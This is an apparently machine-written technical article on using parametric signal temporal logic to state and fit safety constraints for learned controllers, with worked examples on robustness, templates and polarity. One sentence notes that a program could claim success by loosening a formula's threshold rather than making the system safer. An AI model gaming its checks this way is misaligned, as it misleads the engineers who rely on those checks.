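# Parametric signal temporal logic as a specification language for safety constraints on learned control policies

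## Control policies, signals and safety rules about time

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. An engineer can use it to write "whenever the speed exceeds 4, it falls back to 4 or less within one second" as a formula, and a computer can check whether a recording of the speed satisfies it. Parametric signal temporal logic (PSTL) also lets the engineer fix the form of a requirement but leave some numbers open, such as the 4 or the one second, and estimate them from data later. Engineers first used these languages to test circuits and vehicle controllers, and researchers now also apply them to controllers trained by machine learning.

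Learned controllers need an outside standard because nobody can tell what they will do by inspecting their internals. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that deep neural networks in robotics are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, and are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Such a network has no line of code that limits speed, but an engineer can specify precisely which behaviour is acceptable, then train and test the network against that specification.

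### Policies, rewards and costs

A control policy is a rule that chooses an action from what the controller observes. For a car, the observation might be the current speed and the action a throttle or brake setting. The policies covered here are usually trained neural networks. Running a policy for a while produces a rollout, a recorded trace of one or more signals. A signal is a real-valued quantity as a function of time.

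The standard model for training a policy is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). The word "Markov" marks the central assumption, that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action and not on how the system got there. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy π with a large expected total reward

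J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning algorithm runs the policy, observes the rewards, and adjusts the network so that actions that led to high totals become more likely.

Safety is awkward to express as part of a single total reward. If the reward increases with distance covered and subtracts a penalty for speeding, the designer has to guess how large the penalty should be relative to the reward for distance. A constrained MDP removes this guess by adding a separate cost c(s, a) and a limit d. The algorithm then maximises J(π) among the policies whose expected total cost is at most d. For instance, if each step above the speed limit has a cost of 1, d is the highest average number of speeding steps the designer will tolerate.

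### What a running total misses

Neither a reward nor a cost on speed and action can capture a requirement such as "return below the limit within two seconds". A small example shows why. Suppose a car drives at either 3 or 5, its actions are to speed up, hold or brake, and the rule is that whenever the speed exceeds 4 it must be at most 4 again within two steps. Here are three possible traces:

- A: 3, 5, 5, 3, 5, 5, 3
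- B: 3, 5, 5, 5, 3, 5, 3
- C: 3, 5, 3, 5, 5, 5, 3

Trace A obeys the rule, but traces B and C break it because each has three samples in a row at speed 5. All three traces consist of two accelerations, two holds at speed 5 and two brakings, in different orders. Without discounting, any reward function that depends only on speed and action therefore gives them the same total.

Discounting breaks the tie, but not in a useful way. Write J(A), J(B) and J(C) for the three discounted totals. Subtracting term by term gives

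J(A) − J(B) = γ (J(C) − J(A)).

If the reward ranks the compliant trace A above B, the left side is positive, so the right side is too, and the violating trace C ranks above A. No choice of numbers puts A on top. The same goes for the cost in a constrained MDP, which is just another function of state and action. (There is a further problem with the cost: the limit applies to an expected total, so individual rollouts can overshoot it badly while the average stays within bounds.)

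A forbidden region, meaning a set of states that the policy must never enter, cannot express the rule either. If the designer forbids speeds above 4, trace A becomes illegal although the rule permits it. If the designer allows them, B and C pass although they break the rule. The rule accepts a speed of 5 for two samples but not for a third, and a region defined only by speed cannot represent that count.

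The designer could add a clock to the state that records how long the speed has been above 4. An ordinary reward or a forbidden region can then enforce the rule, and methods for training policies under timed constraints rely on versions of this approach. Someone still has to write the requirement down and then work out which clocks it needs. Manganaris and colleagues hold that reward functions lack the expressive power to define temporally extended tasks "formally and concisely". Their claim seems to rest mainly on concision, since enough extra state can make up for much of the missing expressiveness.

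### From temporal logic to signals

Decades earlier, computer scientists had needed to state requirements about time for software. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for programs in 1977. Its formulas combine propositions that are true or false at each step, using the logical operators "not", "and" and "or" and the temporal operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Manganaris and colleagues illustrate LTL with a robot in an office building that must visit two offices again and again, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and reach the break room at least once.

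LTL has operators for the order of events but none for deadlines. "Eventually p" is true however long p takes to arrive, and *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) remarks that clients may be unhappy with a wait that has no limit. When time moves in discrete steps, one can require that q follows p after two or three steps by writing "next next q, or next next next q". This gets clumsy for long delays, and continuous time has no next moment. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each operator, so the same requirement becomes "eventually[2,3] q".

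Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the time intervals of metric temporal logic (MTL) and replaces propositions with numerical comparisons such as speed > 4. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced STL along with an algorithm for checking recorded signals. The two logics differ little, because a proposition in MTL can also name a set of signal values, and results about one often apply to the other.

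Signal temporal logic was first applied to analog and mixed-signal circuits, where engineers check voltages as well as zeros and ones. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* gives a typical requirement. A signal x must always stay between −6 and 6, and whenever a trigger fires, x must come within 1 of zero in at most 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. With different units, the same rule could apply to a robot arm.

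The usual way of applying STL also comes from work on circuits. Simulating a few nanoseconds of a complex circuit can take hours or days, according to Ničković (2008), in *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties*, and exhaustive proof is mostly out of reach for continuous systems. Ničković therefore uses monitoring, which checks whether one recorded behaviour satisfies the formula, rather than verification, which would establish that every behaviour the system can produce satisfies it. Bartocci and colleagues give algorithms that check a trace in time proportional to its number of samples, whereas proving that a system satisfies an STL formula is undecidable even for simple classes of systems, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. The added difficulty of a richer language therefore falls mostly on guaranteeing all possible behaviour, and much less on checking recorded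 behaviour.

### Grammar and yes/no meaning

A small grammar generates every STL formula φ over a signal x:

φ ::= true | f(x) ≥ c | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂

Here f is a function that turns the signal's current value into one number, c is a constant, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and [a,b] is an interval of time counted from the present moment. The other comparisons (≤, <, >) are available too. Whether a formula holds at time t follows from its parts:

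- f(x) ≥ c holds at t if the value f(x(t)) is at least c.
- ¬φ holds at t if φ does not, and φ₁ ∧ φ₂ holds at t if both parts do.
- φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂ holds at t if φ₂ holds at some moment t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ₁ holds from t up to t′.

The remaining operators are abbreviations. "Eventually[a,b] φ" stands for "true until[a,b] φ", so φ must hold at some moment in the window. "Always[a,b] φ" stands for "not eventually[a,b] not φ", so φ must hold at every moment in it. An operator without an interval covers all times from now on. The disjunction φ₁ ∨ φ₂ ("or") comes from "not" and "and" in the usual way, and the implication φ₁ → φ₂ means ¬φ₁ ∨ φ₂. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at time 0. (Definitions of "until" differ on whether φ₁ must also hold at the two endpoints. Nothing below depends on it.)

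Take now a speed signal sampled at t = 0 to 9, with the values 2, 3, 5, 6, 4, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2, and the rule "always, if speed exceeds 4, it is at most 4 within 1 step":

always ( speed > 4 → eventually[0,1] (speed ≤ 4) )

The speed exceeds 4 at only two samples, t = 2, where it is 5, and t = 3, where it is 6. It is back at 4 one step after t = 3, which meets the deadline. But one step after t = 2 it is still above 4, so the implication fails at t = 2 and the whole formula is false.

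At t = 9, the window reaches to t = 10, where the recording has no sample. Bartocci and colleagues evaluate the operators on the recorded part only. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015), a study of automotive controllers, extends the last value forever. Both conventions give the same result here because the final speed of 2 is harmless. If the recording had stopped at a speed of 5, both would have given a violation, even though the car might have braked one step later. Bartocci and colleagues also describe a three-valued reading that returns "unknown" in such cases. When a formula contains a deadline, the result at the last step of a rollout may therefore be unreliable.

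### Robustness: a margin instead of a verdict

A yes or no discards a lot. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, show two signals that both satisfy the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One does so comfortably and the other barely, and a little noise turns the second into a violation. Their remedy is to replace the verdict with a number, the robustness ρ. It is positive when the signal satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative when the signal violates it, and its size is a margin of error. For STL the rules, as Jin and colleagues state them, mirror the grammar:

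- ρ(f(x) ≥ c, t) = f(x(t)) − c
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ₁ ∧ φ₂, t) = min( ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t) )
- ρ(φ₁ ∨ φ₂, t) = max( ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t) )
- ρ(always[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(eventually[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same window

For "φ₁ until φ₂", each candidate time t′ is assigned the smaller of the robustness of φ₂ at t′ and the lowest robustness of φ₁ before t′. The robustness of the whole formula is the largest of these values. The robustness definitions use the minimum because a conjunction is only as safe as its weakest part, and the maximum because a set of alternatives is as good as its best option. In continuous time, infimum and supremum replace minimum and maximum.

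In the speed example, speed ≤ 4 and the negation of speed > 4 both have robustness 4 − speed. The implication is an "or" between that negation and the "eventually" clause, so its robustness at time t is the larger of 4 − speed(t) and 4 − speed(t + 1).

| t | speed | 4 − speed | robustness of the implication at t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | max(2, 1) = 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | max(1, −1) = 1 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | max(−1, −2) = −1 |
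| 3 | 6 | −2 | max(−2, 0) = 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | max(0, 1) = 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | max(1, 2) = 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | max(2, 0) = 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | max(0, 1) = 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | max(1, 2) = 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 (end of trace) |

The outer "always" takes the minimum of the last column, which is −1, set at t = 2.

Fainekos and Pappas prove that if the robustness is not zero, every trace that differs from the recorded one by less than the robustness's absolute value at every sample receives the same verdict. Here, a speedometer error smaller than 1 cannot have produced a false alarm, because the speed would still be above 4 at t = 2 and above 5 at t = 3. An error of exactly 1 would be enough, since a speed of 4 at t = 2 does not exceed the limit and the trace would then comply. Lowering the speed at t = 3 from 6 to 4 would also make the trace comply, but this takes a change of 2, and the maximum in the rule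 corresponds to the smaller change.

The repaired trace has a robustness of exactly 0, which the literature interprets in different ways. Jin and colleagues count zero as satisfaction. Fainekos and Pappas point out that zero doesn't show whether a trace satisfies the rule, because robustness is the same whether or not the permitted set includes its boundary. If the rule required a speed strictly below 4, the repaired trace would violate it and still have a robustness of 0. In practice, it seems wise to require a small positive margin.

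The computed value can also fall short of the true margin, which is an error on the cautious side. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0, under the requirement that it always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Any value between −2 and 2 is acceptable, so the true margin is 2, but the rules return 1 because they measure the distance to the edge of each interval separately and keep the larger. Fainekos and Pappas show that the computed value equals the true margin for satisfied formulas that use only "and" and "always" and negate only single comparisons.

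The information that robustness ignores is a more serious problem for anyone training a policy. The minimum and maximum select one sample, so small changes elsewhere in the trace don't affect the score. Smoothed versions of the two operators exist partly for this reason. Robustness also ignores duration. In the example, the car returns to 4 one step after the deadline and scores −1. A car that reached 5 at t = 2 and stayed there to the end of the recording would also score −1, though it never recovers. The score measures how far the speed is from compliance, not how late the recovery comes. According to *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), Donzé and Maler (2010) made a first attempt at a separate robustness in time in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. The 2022 paper analyzes that measure and its use in designing controllers.

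The choice of units can also make a robustness score misleading. Jin and colleagues consider an automatic transmission that must keep the vehicle at or below 120 mph and the engine at or below 4,500 rpm. The robustness of the combined rule is the smaller of the two margins, even though they are in different units. Suppose a test drive peaks at 110 mph and 4,480 rpm. The margins are 10 mph and 20 rpm, so the robustness is 10 and speed looks like the critical quantity. But the engine is proportionally much closer to its limit, with less than 0.5 percent to spare against about 8 percent for speed. Expressing the speed in kilometres per hour would raise the score to about 16, although the car's behaviour would be the same. Breach, the software tool that Jin and colleagues use, lets the engineer weight each comparison to put the quantities on a common scale. The choice of weights then determines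 which near-violation sets the score.

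## How a formula with parameters states a safety constraint

The speed rule from the previous section, "always, if speed exceeds 4, it is at most 4 within 1 step", contains two numbers someone had to choose. Engineers often know the form of a rule before they know its numbers. Jin and colleagues found car-industry requirements as vague as "signal should eventually settle", which doesn't specify how close to the target the signal must come or how soon. Parametric signal temporal logic (PSTL) treats such missing numbers as named unknowns.

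Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, introduced the language in 2011. They kept the grammar of STL and made two changes. The threshold in a comparison can be a magnitude parameter, such as p in speed ≤ p, and either end of a time interval can be a timing parameter, such as s in eventually[0,s]. A formula with such unknowns is a template. The speed rule becomes

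φ(p, s) = always ( speed > p → eventually[0,s] (speed ≤ p) )

A valuation assigns a number to every parameter, which turns the template into an ordinary STL formula. Setting p = 4 and s = 1 gives the earlier rule, which the speed trace violated.

With a template, one can ask which versions of a rule a trace satisfies. The set of all such valuations is the validity domain of the template for that trace:

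D(x, φ) = { (p, s) : the trace x satisfies φ(p, s) }

For several traces, the validity domain is the intersection of the traces' individual domains, so a new trace can remove valuations but never add any. Most valuations in the domain are uninformative, such as one stating that a car never goes faster than 500 mph. Jin and colleagues therefore look for tight valuations, which the data satisfy but would violate after a change of some small chosen size.

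### Parameters of the rule and parameters of the system

The word "parameter" can refer to a number in the formula or to a property of the controlled system. *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formula with fixed numbers. The formula requires a quadrotor never to rise above 1.4 m, to stay at or above 0.9 m from the first second on, and to keep its vertical speed at or below 0.1 m/s from the third second on. The algorithm keeps these numbers fixed and adjusts the masses of the quadrotor's body and rotors, two lengths and two control gains. The weights of a neural network policy are also parameters of the controlled system.

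Changing a gain or a weight changes the traces, while changing p or s changes only which traces are acceptable. A program that can change both kinds of value could report success by raising p, without making anything safer. From here on, "parameter" means a parameter of the formula unless the text says otherwise.

### A small library of templates

Jin and colleagues collected templates for control systems from conversations with designers. The table below lists their templates for a fixed limit, overshoot, settling and dwell time, in slightly simplified notation. It also includes two common forms for excursions and hazards. Here r is the value that the signal y should follow, and T is the length of the recording.

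| Constraint | Template | Meaning of the parameters | Effect of raising them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | always (x ≤ p) | p: highest permitted value | easier to satisfy |
| Bounded excursion | always (x > p → eventually[0,s] (x ≤ p)) | p: normal limit; s: longest time until the return | both easier |
| Overshoot | always[a,b] (y − r < c) | c: bound on the excess over the target | easier |
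| Settling | always (disturbance → always[η,T] (distance of y from r < δ)) | η: time allowed for settling; δ: tolerance afterwards | both easier |
| Minimum dwell time | always (system enters mode m → always[ε,τ] (mode = m)) | τ: shortest permitted stay in the mode | harder |
| Response to a hazard | always (distance < d → eventually[0,s] (speed ≤ q)) | d: distance that counts as a hazard; s: time to react; q: speed considered safe | d harder; s and q easier |

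A bounded excursion puts no ceiling on the height of the excursion. A car that jumps to 100 for a single sample satisfies the template with p = 4 and s = 1, so an engineer would normally add a fixed limit with a higher threshold. The template also permits a signal to dip below the limit for an instant and then climb again. Trace A in the previous section (3, 5, 5, 3, 5, 5, 3) does exactly this. Asarin and colleagues use a stricter form with a hold time h:

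always ( x ≥ p → eventually[0,s] always[0,h] (x < p) )

The signal must now drop below p within time s and then stay there for at least time h. With p = 4 and s = 2, trace A passes if h is 0 and fails if h is 1. Asarin and colleagues consider this form relevant to systems ranging from heart pacemakers to nuclear power plant cooling.

Overshoot and settling time describe how a controlled quantity reaches a new target. *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft climbing from 8,000 to 10,000 m. An overshoot limit of 20 m means it must not go above 10,020 m, and the settling time is how long it takes to reach the range 10,000 ± 10 m and stay there. The settling template in the table seems meant for one disturbance per recording. It requires the signal to stay within the tolerance from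 η after a disturbance until the end of the recording, so a second disturbance that pushes the signal out violates it, however fast the recovery. The form with a hold time doesn't have this problem.

The dwell-time template limits how often a system switches between modes. In a car, rapid gear changes cause abrupt changes in torque and a jerky ride. The template expresses "system enters mode m" as "the mode is not m, and within ε it is m", where ε is about one sampling step. For a learned policy, the modes could be "accelerate" and "brake", and the minimum dwell time τ would prevent the policy from switching rapidly between them.

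A trace satisfies a template of the form "if this happens, that must follow" if the premise is never true, which is a weakness when the parameter values come from data. For example, if no rollout brings the robot closer to an obstacle than d, every trace satisfies the hazard template for every s and q, and the recordings contain no information about reaction times. Mandrioli and colleagues found a related limit for templates about overshoot and settling after a change of target. The STL versions apply only where the target jumps in steps, and in many recordings it changes gradually.

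An engineer can join several templates with "and", but hand-picked numbers may then contradict each other without anyone noticing. Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, discuss two requirements for a railway system:

- always[3,50] eventually[5,20] (a ≥ 80)
- always[10,60] ( a ≥ 80 → always[20,40] (a < 60) )

The first formula requires the angle a to reach 80 at least once in every window of 15 steps that starts between steps 8 and 55. The second requires the angle to stay below 60 from 20 to 40 steps after each time it reaches 80. No signal can satisfy both. For example, if the angle is 80 at step 20, the second formula requires it to stay below 60 between steps 40 and 60, but the first requires it to reach 80 between steps 40 and 55. Parameter values estimated from recordings avoid this conflict if every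 recording satisfies every formula, since any one of the recordings then proves that the formulas are compatible.

### One recording and five tight rules

The speed trace has the values 2, 3, 5, 6, 4, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2 at t = 0 to 9. For a given threshold p, we can find the smallest deadline s for which the trace satisfies φ(p, s). When p = 4, the speed exceeds the threshold at t = 2 and t = 3 and returns to 4 at t = 4. The longest wait is two steps, starting at t = 2, so s must be at least 2. The result is the same for p = 4.9, because no sample lies between 4 and 5. When p = 5, only the sample at t = 3 exceeds the threshold, and the speed falls below 5 one step later, so the smallest s is 1.

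| Threshold p | Smallest deadline s |
|---|---|
| below 2 | none, since the speed never falls that low |
| 2 to just under 3 | 5 |
| 3 to just under 4 | 3 |
| 4 to just under 5 | 2 |
| 5 to just under 6 | 1 |
| 6 and above | 0 |

With p and s as the axes, the boundary of the validity domain is a staircase that descends from left to right, with corners at (2, 5), (3, 3), (4, 2), (5, 1) and (6, 0). Lowering either number at a corner makes the formula false, so all five corners are as strict as the trace allows. The boundary is a Pareto front, because a lower threshold requires a longer deadline. Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015), in *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, suggest using it to see how far one parameter has to move if the other changes by a certain amount. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 adds one step to the deadline,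 and lowering it from 3 to 2 adds two more.

The five rules fit the recorded drive equally well but give different results for other drives. A car that travels at a steady 6 forever satisfies only (6, 0), while a car that goes from 2 to 7 and back to 2 in consecutive samples satisfies every rule except (6, 0). The recording doesn't show which of these two cars is dangerous. Someone who knows the vehicle has to determine whether the harm comes from brief high speeds or long moderate ones.

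An engineer can choose among the valid parameter values by setting a priority order. Minimising p first and then s gives (2, 5), while the opposite order gives (6, 0). Jin and colleagues obtained two such points for the settling behaviour of a fuel controller, which keeps the ratio of air to fuel near a reference value. Minimising the tolerance first gave a tolerance of 0.005 and a settling time of 1.405. Minimising the settling time first reduced it to 1.244 but increased the tolerance to 0.0075. With two parameters, a priority order alone can find only the two ends of the staircase, which may be the least sensible rules on it. Adding an upper bound on one parameter lets the engineer reach points in between. For example, if the longest tolerable excursion is 3 steps, minimising p under that bound gives (3, 3).

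A rule can also require all five corners at once. The recorded drive satisfies this conjunction but no stricter rule built from the same template. However, the conjunction rejects both of the cars above, one of which may well be harmless, and because it is based on a single drive, it probably reflects chance features of that drive. A second recording would shift some of the corners outwards.

### Polarity and where it fails

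The staircase has its simple shape because raising p or s can never turn a satisfied formula into a violated one. Asarin and colleagues call this positive polarity. Formally, a template φ is monotonically increasing in p if, with the other parameters fixed, every trace that satisfies φ(p) also satisfies φ(p′) for all p′ ≥ p. A parameter has negative polarity if raising it can never turn a violated formula into a satisfied one.

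Often one can read the polarity off the formula:

- A magnitude parameter is positive in f(x) < p and negative in f(x) > p.
- A timing parameter is positive at the upper end of an "eventually" or "until" interval, because a longer window contains more chances, and negative at the lower end.
- Each "not" reverses the sign. "Always" is "not eventually not", so a longer window makes it harder to satisfy.

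The parameter p occurs twice in the speed template. It is positive in speed ≤ p and negative in speed > p, but the second comparison is on the left side of an implication, which counts as negated, so p is positive there too. Hoxha and colleagues prove that a parameter can appear any number of times as long as all its occurrences have the same polarity. The 2016 paper *Logic-based Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data* uses the name monotonic PSTL for the fragment in which every parameter has a fixed polarity.

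Polarity saves a great deal of computation. Checking a grid with 100 values for each of three parameters takes a million evaluations. If all the parameters have positive polarity, a formula that holds at one point also holds at every point with equal or larger values, and one that fails also fails at every point with equal or smaller values. Those points need no evaluation, and the algorithms that compute validity domains rely on this. A safety engineer can also use polarity to decide which way to round a parameter. Lowering a parameter with positive polarity makes the rule stricter, so a margin in that direction is always cautious.

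A sliding time window can break this pattern. The formula "always[s,s+1] (speed ≤ 4)" requires the speed to be at most 4 at samples s and s+1. On the speed trace, it is true for s = 0, false for s = 1, 2 and 3, and true again for s = 4 to 8. Because the formula is true at both ends of the range, a search that checked only those two values could miss the failures in between.

A sliding band of values has the same effect. Asarin and colleagues mention a condition of the form p + a < x < p + b, which fixes the width of the band and leaves only its position unknown. The rule "always, the speed is at least p and at most p + 5" is true of the speed trace exactly when p lies between 1 and 2. Both ends of that interval are tight, because the highest speed touches the upper edge of the band at p = 1 and the lowest speed touches the lower edge at p = 2. At p = 1.5 there is a margin of 0.5 on each side.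 Asarin and colleagues remark that in such cases it may be safer to choose a valuation deep inside the validity domain, and that tightness and robustness are conflicting goals. These goals also conflict for monotonic templates, because a tight limit leaves the recorded behaviour almost no margin.

### Deciding whether a template is monotonic

The rules for reading off polarity are reliable when they give an answer, but they miss some monotonic templates. Jin and colleagues give this example:

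always[τ,τ+1] ( x ≥ 3 → eventually (x < 3) )

Both ends of the window move with τ, so the rules don't determine whether the template is monotonic, but it is monotonically decreasing in τ. If it holds for some τ, the signal is below 3 at τ or later. Any earlier excursion is therefore also followed by a return below 3, so the template still holds when the window moves earlier.

No algorithm can recognise all such cases. Jin and colleagues prove this by showing that an algorithm for monotonicity would also solve a problem already known to be unsolvable. Take any template φ(τ) with one timing parameter τ ≥ 0, and build a new one:

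ψ(τ) = (τ = 0) ∨ φ(τ)

Every signal satisfies ψ at τ = 0. If ψ is monotonically increasing, every signal must also satisfy ψ at every larger τ, which is possible only if every signal satisfies φ there. Conversely, if every signal satisfies φ at every τ, then ψ is always true and so monotonically increasing. A test for monotonicity could therefore determine whether every signal satisfies φ, or equivalently, whether any signal satisfies "not φ". No algorithm can determine this for metric temporal logic, and hence none can for STL in full generality.

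The proof needs the unrestricted language in continuous time, which makes it less of an obstacle for learned policies. Melani and colleagues point out that satisfiability is decidable for STL with bounded intervals longer than a single instant. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. For finite signals in continuous time, Yu, Lee and Bae (2026), in *Unfolding Continuous Time*, construct a finite graph of the obligations that a formula creates, again with exponential growth. Rollouts are usually sampled at discrete steps, where a bounded formula unrolls into finitely many comparisons. For example, "always[2,3] eventually[0,1] (a ≥ 80)" becomes "a₂ or a₃ is at least 80, and a₃ or a₄ is at least 80". If the comparisons are linear and the timing parameters have finite ranges, monotonicity becomes a finite question about real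 numbers, which is decidable but may be slow to decide.

In practice, Jin and colleagues hand the question to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula with arithmetic true, or proves that there are none. They translate each signal into an unknown function of time, "eventually" into "there is a time" and "always" into "for all times". The solver then looks for two counterexamples:

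- a signal and values τ > τ′ such that the signal satisfies the template at τ but not at τ′
- a signal and values τ < τ′ such that the signal satisfies the template at τ but not at τ′

If the first search provably fails, the template is monotonically decreasing, and if the second does, it is increasing. If both succeed, the template is not monotonic. The solver Z3 needed about a tenth of a second for each of four test templates. It proved that the example above is decreasing and found that "gear i until[s,s+5] gear i + 1", which has a sliding window, is not monotonic. It also proved that all the templates in the automatic transmission study are monotonic. The undecidability result implies that any such solver will fail on some templates, but the ones engineers write seem to be mostly easy to check.

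### What the language cannot state

Jin and colleagues note that STL cannot express Lyapunov stability. An equilibrium at 0 is Lyapunov stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory that starts within δ of it stays within ε forever. (Their printed formula has "eventually" where the standard definition has "always", which would allow the state to move far away first.) STL has no way to write "for every ε there is a δ", because it has operators that range over time but none that range over values. The definition is also about all trajectories of a system. A single trace that starts away from the equilibrium would satisfy it trivially, since one could pick a δ smaller than the starting distance.

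A template can express one instance of stability: "if the distance from 0 is below δ at the start, it always remains below ε". For a chosen ε, one can estimate from traces the largest δ for which this holds. The resulting pair of δ and ε gives a usable safety constraint, but no finite number of such pairs establishes stability, which requires a suitable δ for every positive ε, however small.

The difference between a parameter and a variable inside the formula also matters for more ordinary requirements. *The First-Order Logic of Signals* (Bakhirkin, Ferrère and colleagues, 2018) considers a signal that must settle within 10 time units of each trigger and then stay within 0.5 of some value r for 8 time units. The value of r may differ from one trigger to the next. A PSTL parameter takes one value for the whole formula, so it cannot be 5 after the first trigger and 7 after the second. If the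 signal varies across the full tolerance around both values, no single r fits. An engineer who also makes the tolerance a parameter will get r = 6 with a tolerance of 1.5. This is three times the required tolerance, so the formula permits swings that the real requirement forbids.

STL also cannot compare a signal's values at two moments that the formula itself has to locate. According to Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues, in *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, it therefore cannot limit the amplitude of a spike or an oscillation, or require a signal to rise without dipping. Adding the signal's derivative as another signal helps to locate peaks, but not to measure their height. *On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics* (2012) extends STL with an operator that stores the signal's value at one moment for later comparison.

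The bounded excursion formula also doesn't cap the total time a signal spends above the limit. Trace A is above the limit of 4 at four of its seven samples and still satisfies the formula with s = 2, and a longer trace could continue this pattern indefinitely. For a motor that overheats, the total time may be what matters. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that counts the time steps at which a condition is true and compares the total with a threshold.

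An STL formula applies to one trace at a time, so it can't express statements about several rollouts together, such as "at least 99 percent of rollouts meet the deadline" or "two rollouts that start close together stay close together". *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (2019) defines a logic for such statements. In that paper, PSTL stands for probabilistic STL, not parametric STL.

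More expressive languages take longer to check. Checking time for STL is proportional to the length of the trace. According to Boufaied and colleagues, adding the value-storing operator makes it also grow exponentially with the number of nested uses. The first-order logic of Bakhirkin and colleagues covers every type of requirement in Boufaied and colleagues' survey, but its checking time grows doubly exponentially with the number of quantifiers and signal references, and Boufaied and colleagues found no tool for it.

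Applications differ in how often they need the extra power. Boufaied and colleagues classified 41 requirements for the system that controls a satellite's orientation, and only four involve a spike, an oscillation or a steady fall. Fifteen have the form "if this happens, that follows". For example, the pointing error must be below 2° within 180 seconds of a command to the reaction wheels. Most of the others are limits on a signal or on a quantity computed from several signals. The small library above would cover much of such a list. But these requirements come from one subsystem of one satellite, and a robot that moves among people may need quite different rules.

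### What a wrong template makes unlearnable

Even when the language is rich enough, estimating parameters cannot correct a template that has the wrong form. Suppose a robot drives at up to 2 m/s in empty corridors and at no more than 0.5 m/s when a person is within 1 m. Fitting the template "always (speed ≤ p)" to its recordings gives p = 2, so a policy that passes a person at full speed satisfies the formula. More recordings don't help, because they can only raise p or leave it unchanged. Fitting "always (distance < d → speed ≤ p)" to the same data, with d set to 1 m, gives p = 0.5.

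A template can also tie together two quantities that should be separate. The speed template uses p both for the speed that triggers the rule and for the speed to which the car must return. If the real requirement is that a car above 5 must slow down to 3, no choice of p expresses it. A version with two thresholds does:

always ( speed > p → eventually[0,s] (speed ≤ q) )

On the speed trace, p = 5 and q = 3 require s = 2, because the speed of 6 at t = 3 is followed by a speed of 3 at t = 5. All three parameters have positive polarity, so the template is still easy to handle, but the staircase becomes a surface in three dimensions, which takes more data to determine.

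One could search over the form of the formula as well as its parameter values. Jin and colleagues leave this to future work. Asarin and colleagues warn that the number of combinations grows very quickly unless the search is limited to a small class of templates. They propose responses of the form "always, if φ, then ψ within a certain time", where φ and ψ are simple conditions. Such a class includes the corridor rule only if the distance to the nearest person is a recorded signal, in which case the rule is a response with a deadline of zero.

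## Estimating parameters from acceptable behaviour alone

Once an engineer has chosen a template, they can estimate its parameter values from recordings. Often every recording shows acceptable behaviour, as with the logs of a good driver or of a policy that has run for months without an incident. In *TeLEx*, which presents a fitting tool of the same name, Jha, Tiwari and colleagues point out that self-driving cars provide little other data, because engineers have no recordings of violations and no easy way to provoke them safely to find out where the limits are.

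Recordings of acceptable behaviour can show that a rule is too strict, but never that it is too loose. If a good driver has driven at a speed of 6, a limit of 5 is too strict, but limits of 7, 50 and 1,000 are all consistent with the recording. A paper in *Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design 2020* describes possible solutions ranging from the formula "true", which permits everything, to a formula that permits exactly the recorded traces. Neither extreme is useful, so someone has to decide how closely the rule should fit the recordings.

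Learning theorists have long known about this difficulty. Jha and colleagues cite E. M. Gold's 1967 result that positive examples alone are not enough to identify regular languages, the sets of sequences that a finite-state machine can recognise. In 1969, J. J. Horning showed that positive examples can be enough for certain grammars if they are drawn at random from the grammar's own distribution. Random sampling helps because a behaviour missing from a large sample is probably rare or impossible, an inference that hand-picked recordings don't support.

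### Tight rules and robust rules

Choosing among the valid parameter values by robustness favours the loosest ones. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a car enters a turn at speed 14 and slows to 8 over the next six seconds. The template requires "eventually[0,6] (speed ≤ α)" from the start of the turn. The lowest speed in the window is 8, so the robustness is α − 8, which is 0 for α = 8, 2 for α = 10 and 992 for α = 1,000. A program that maximises robustness will return the largest α in its search range, regardless of how the car behaved.

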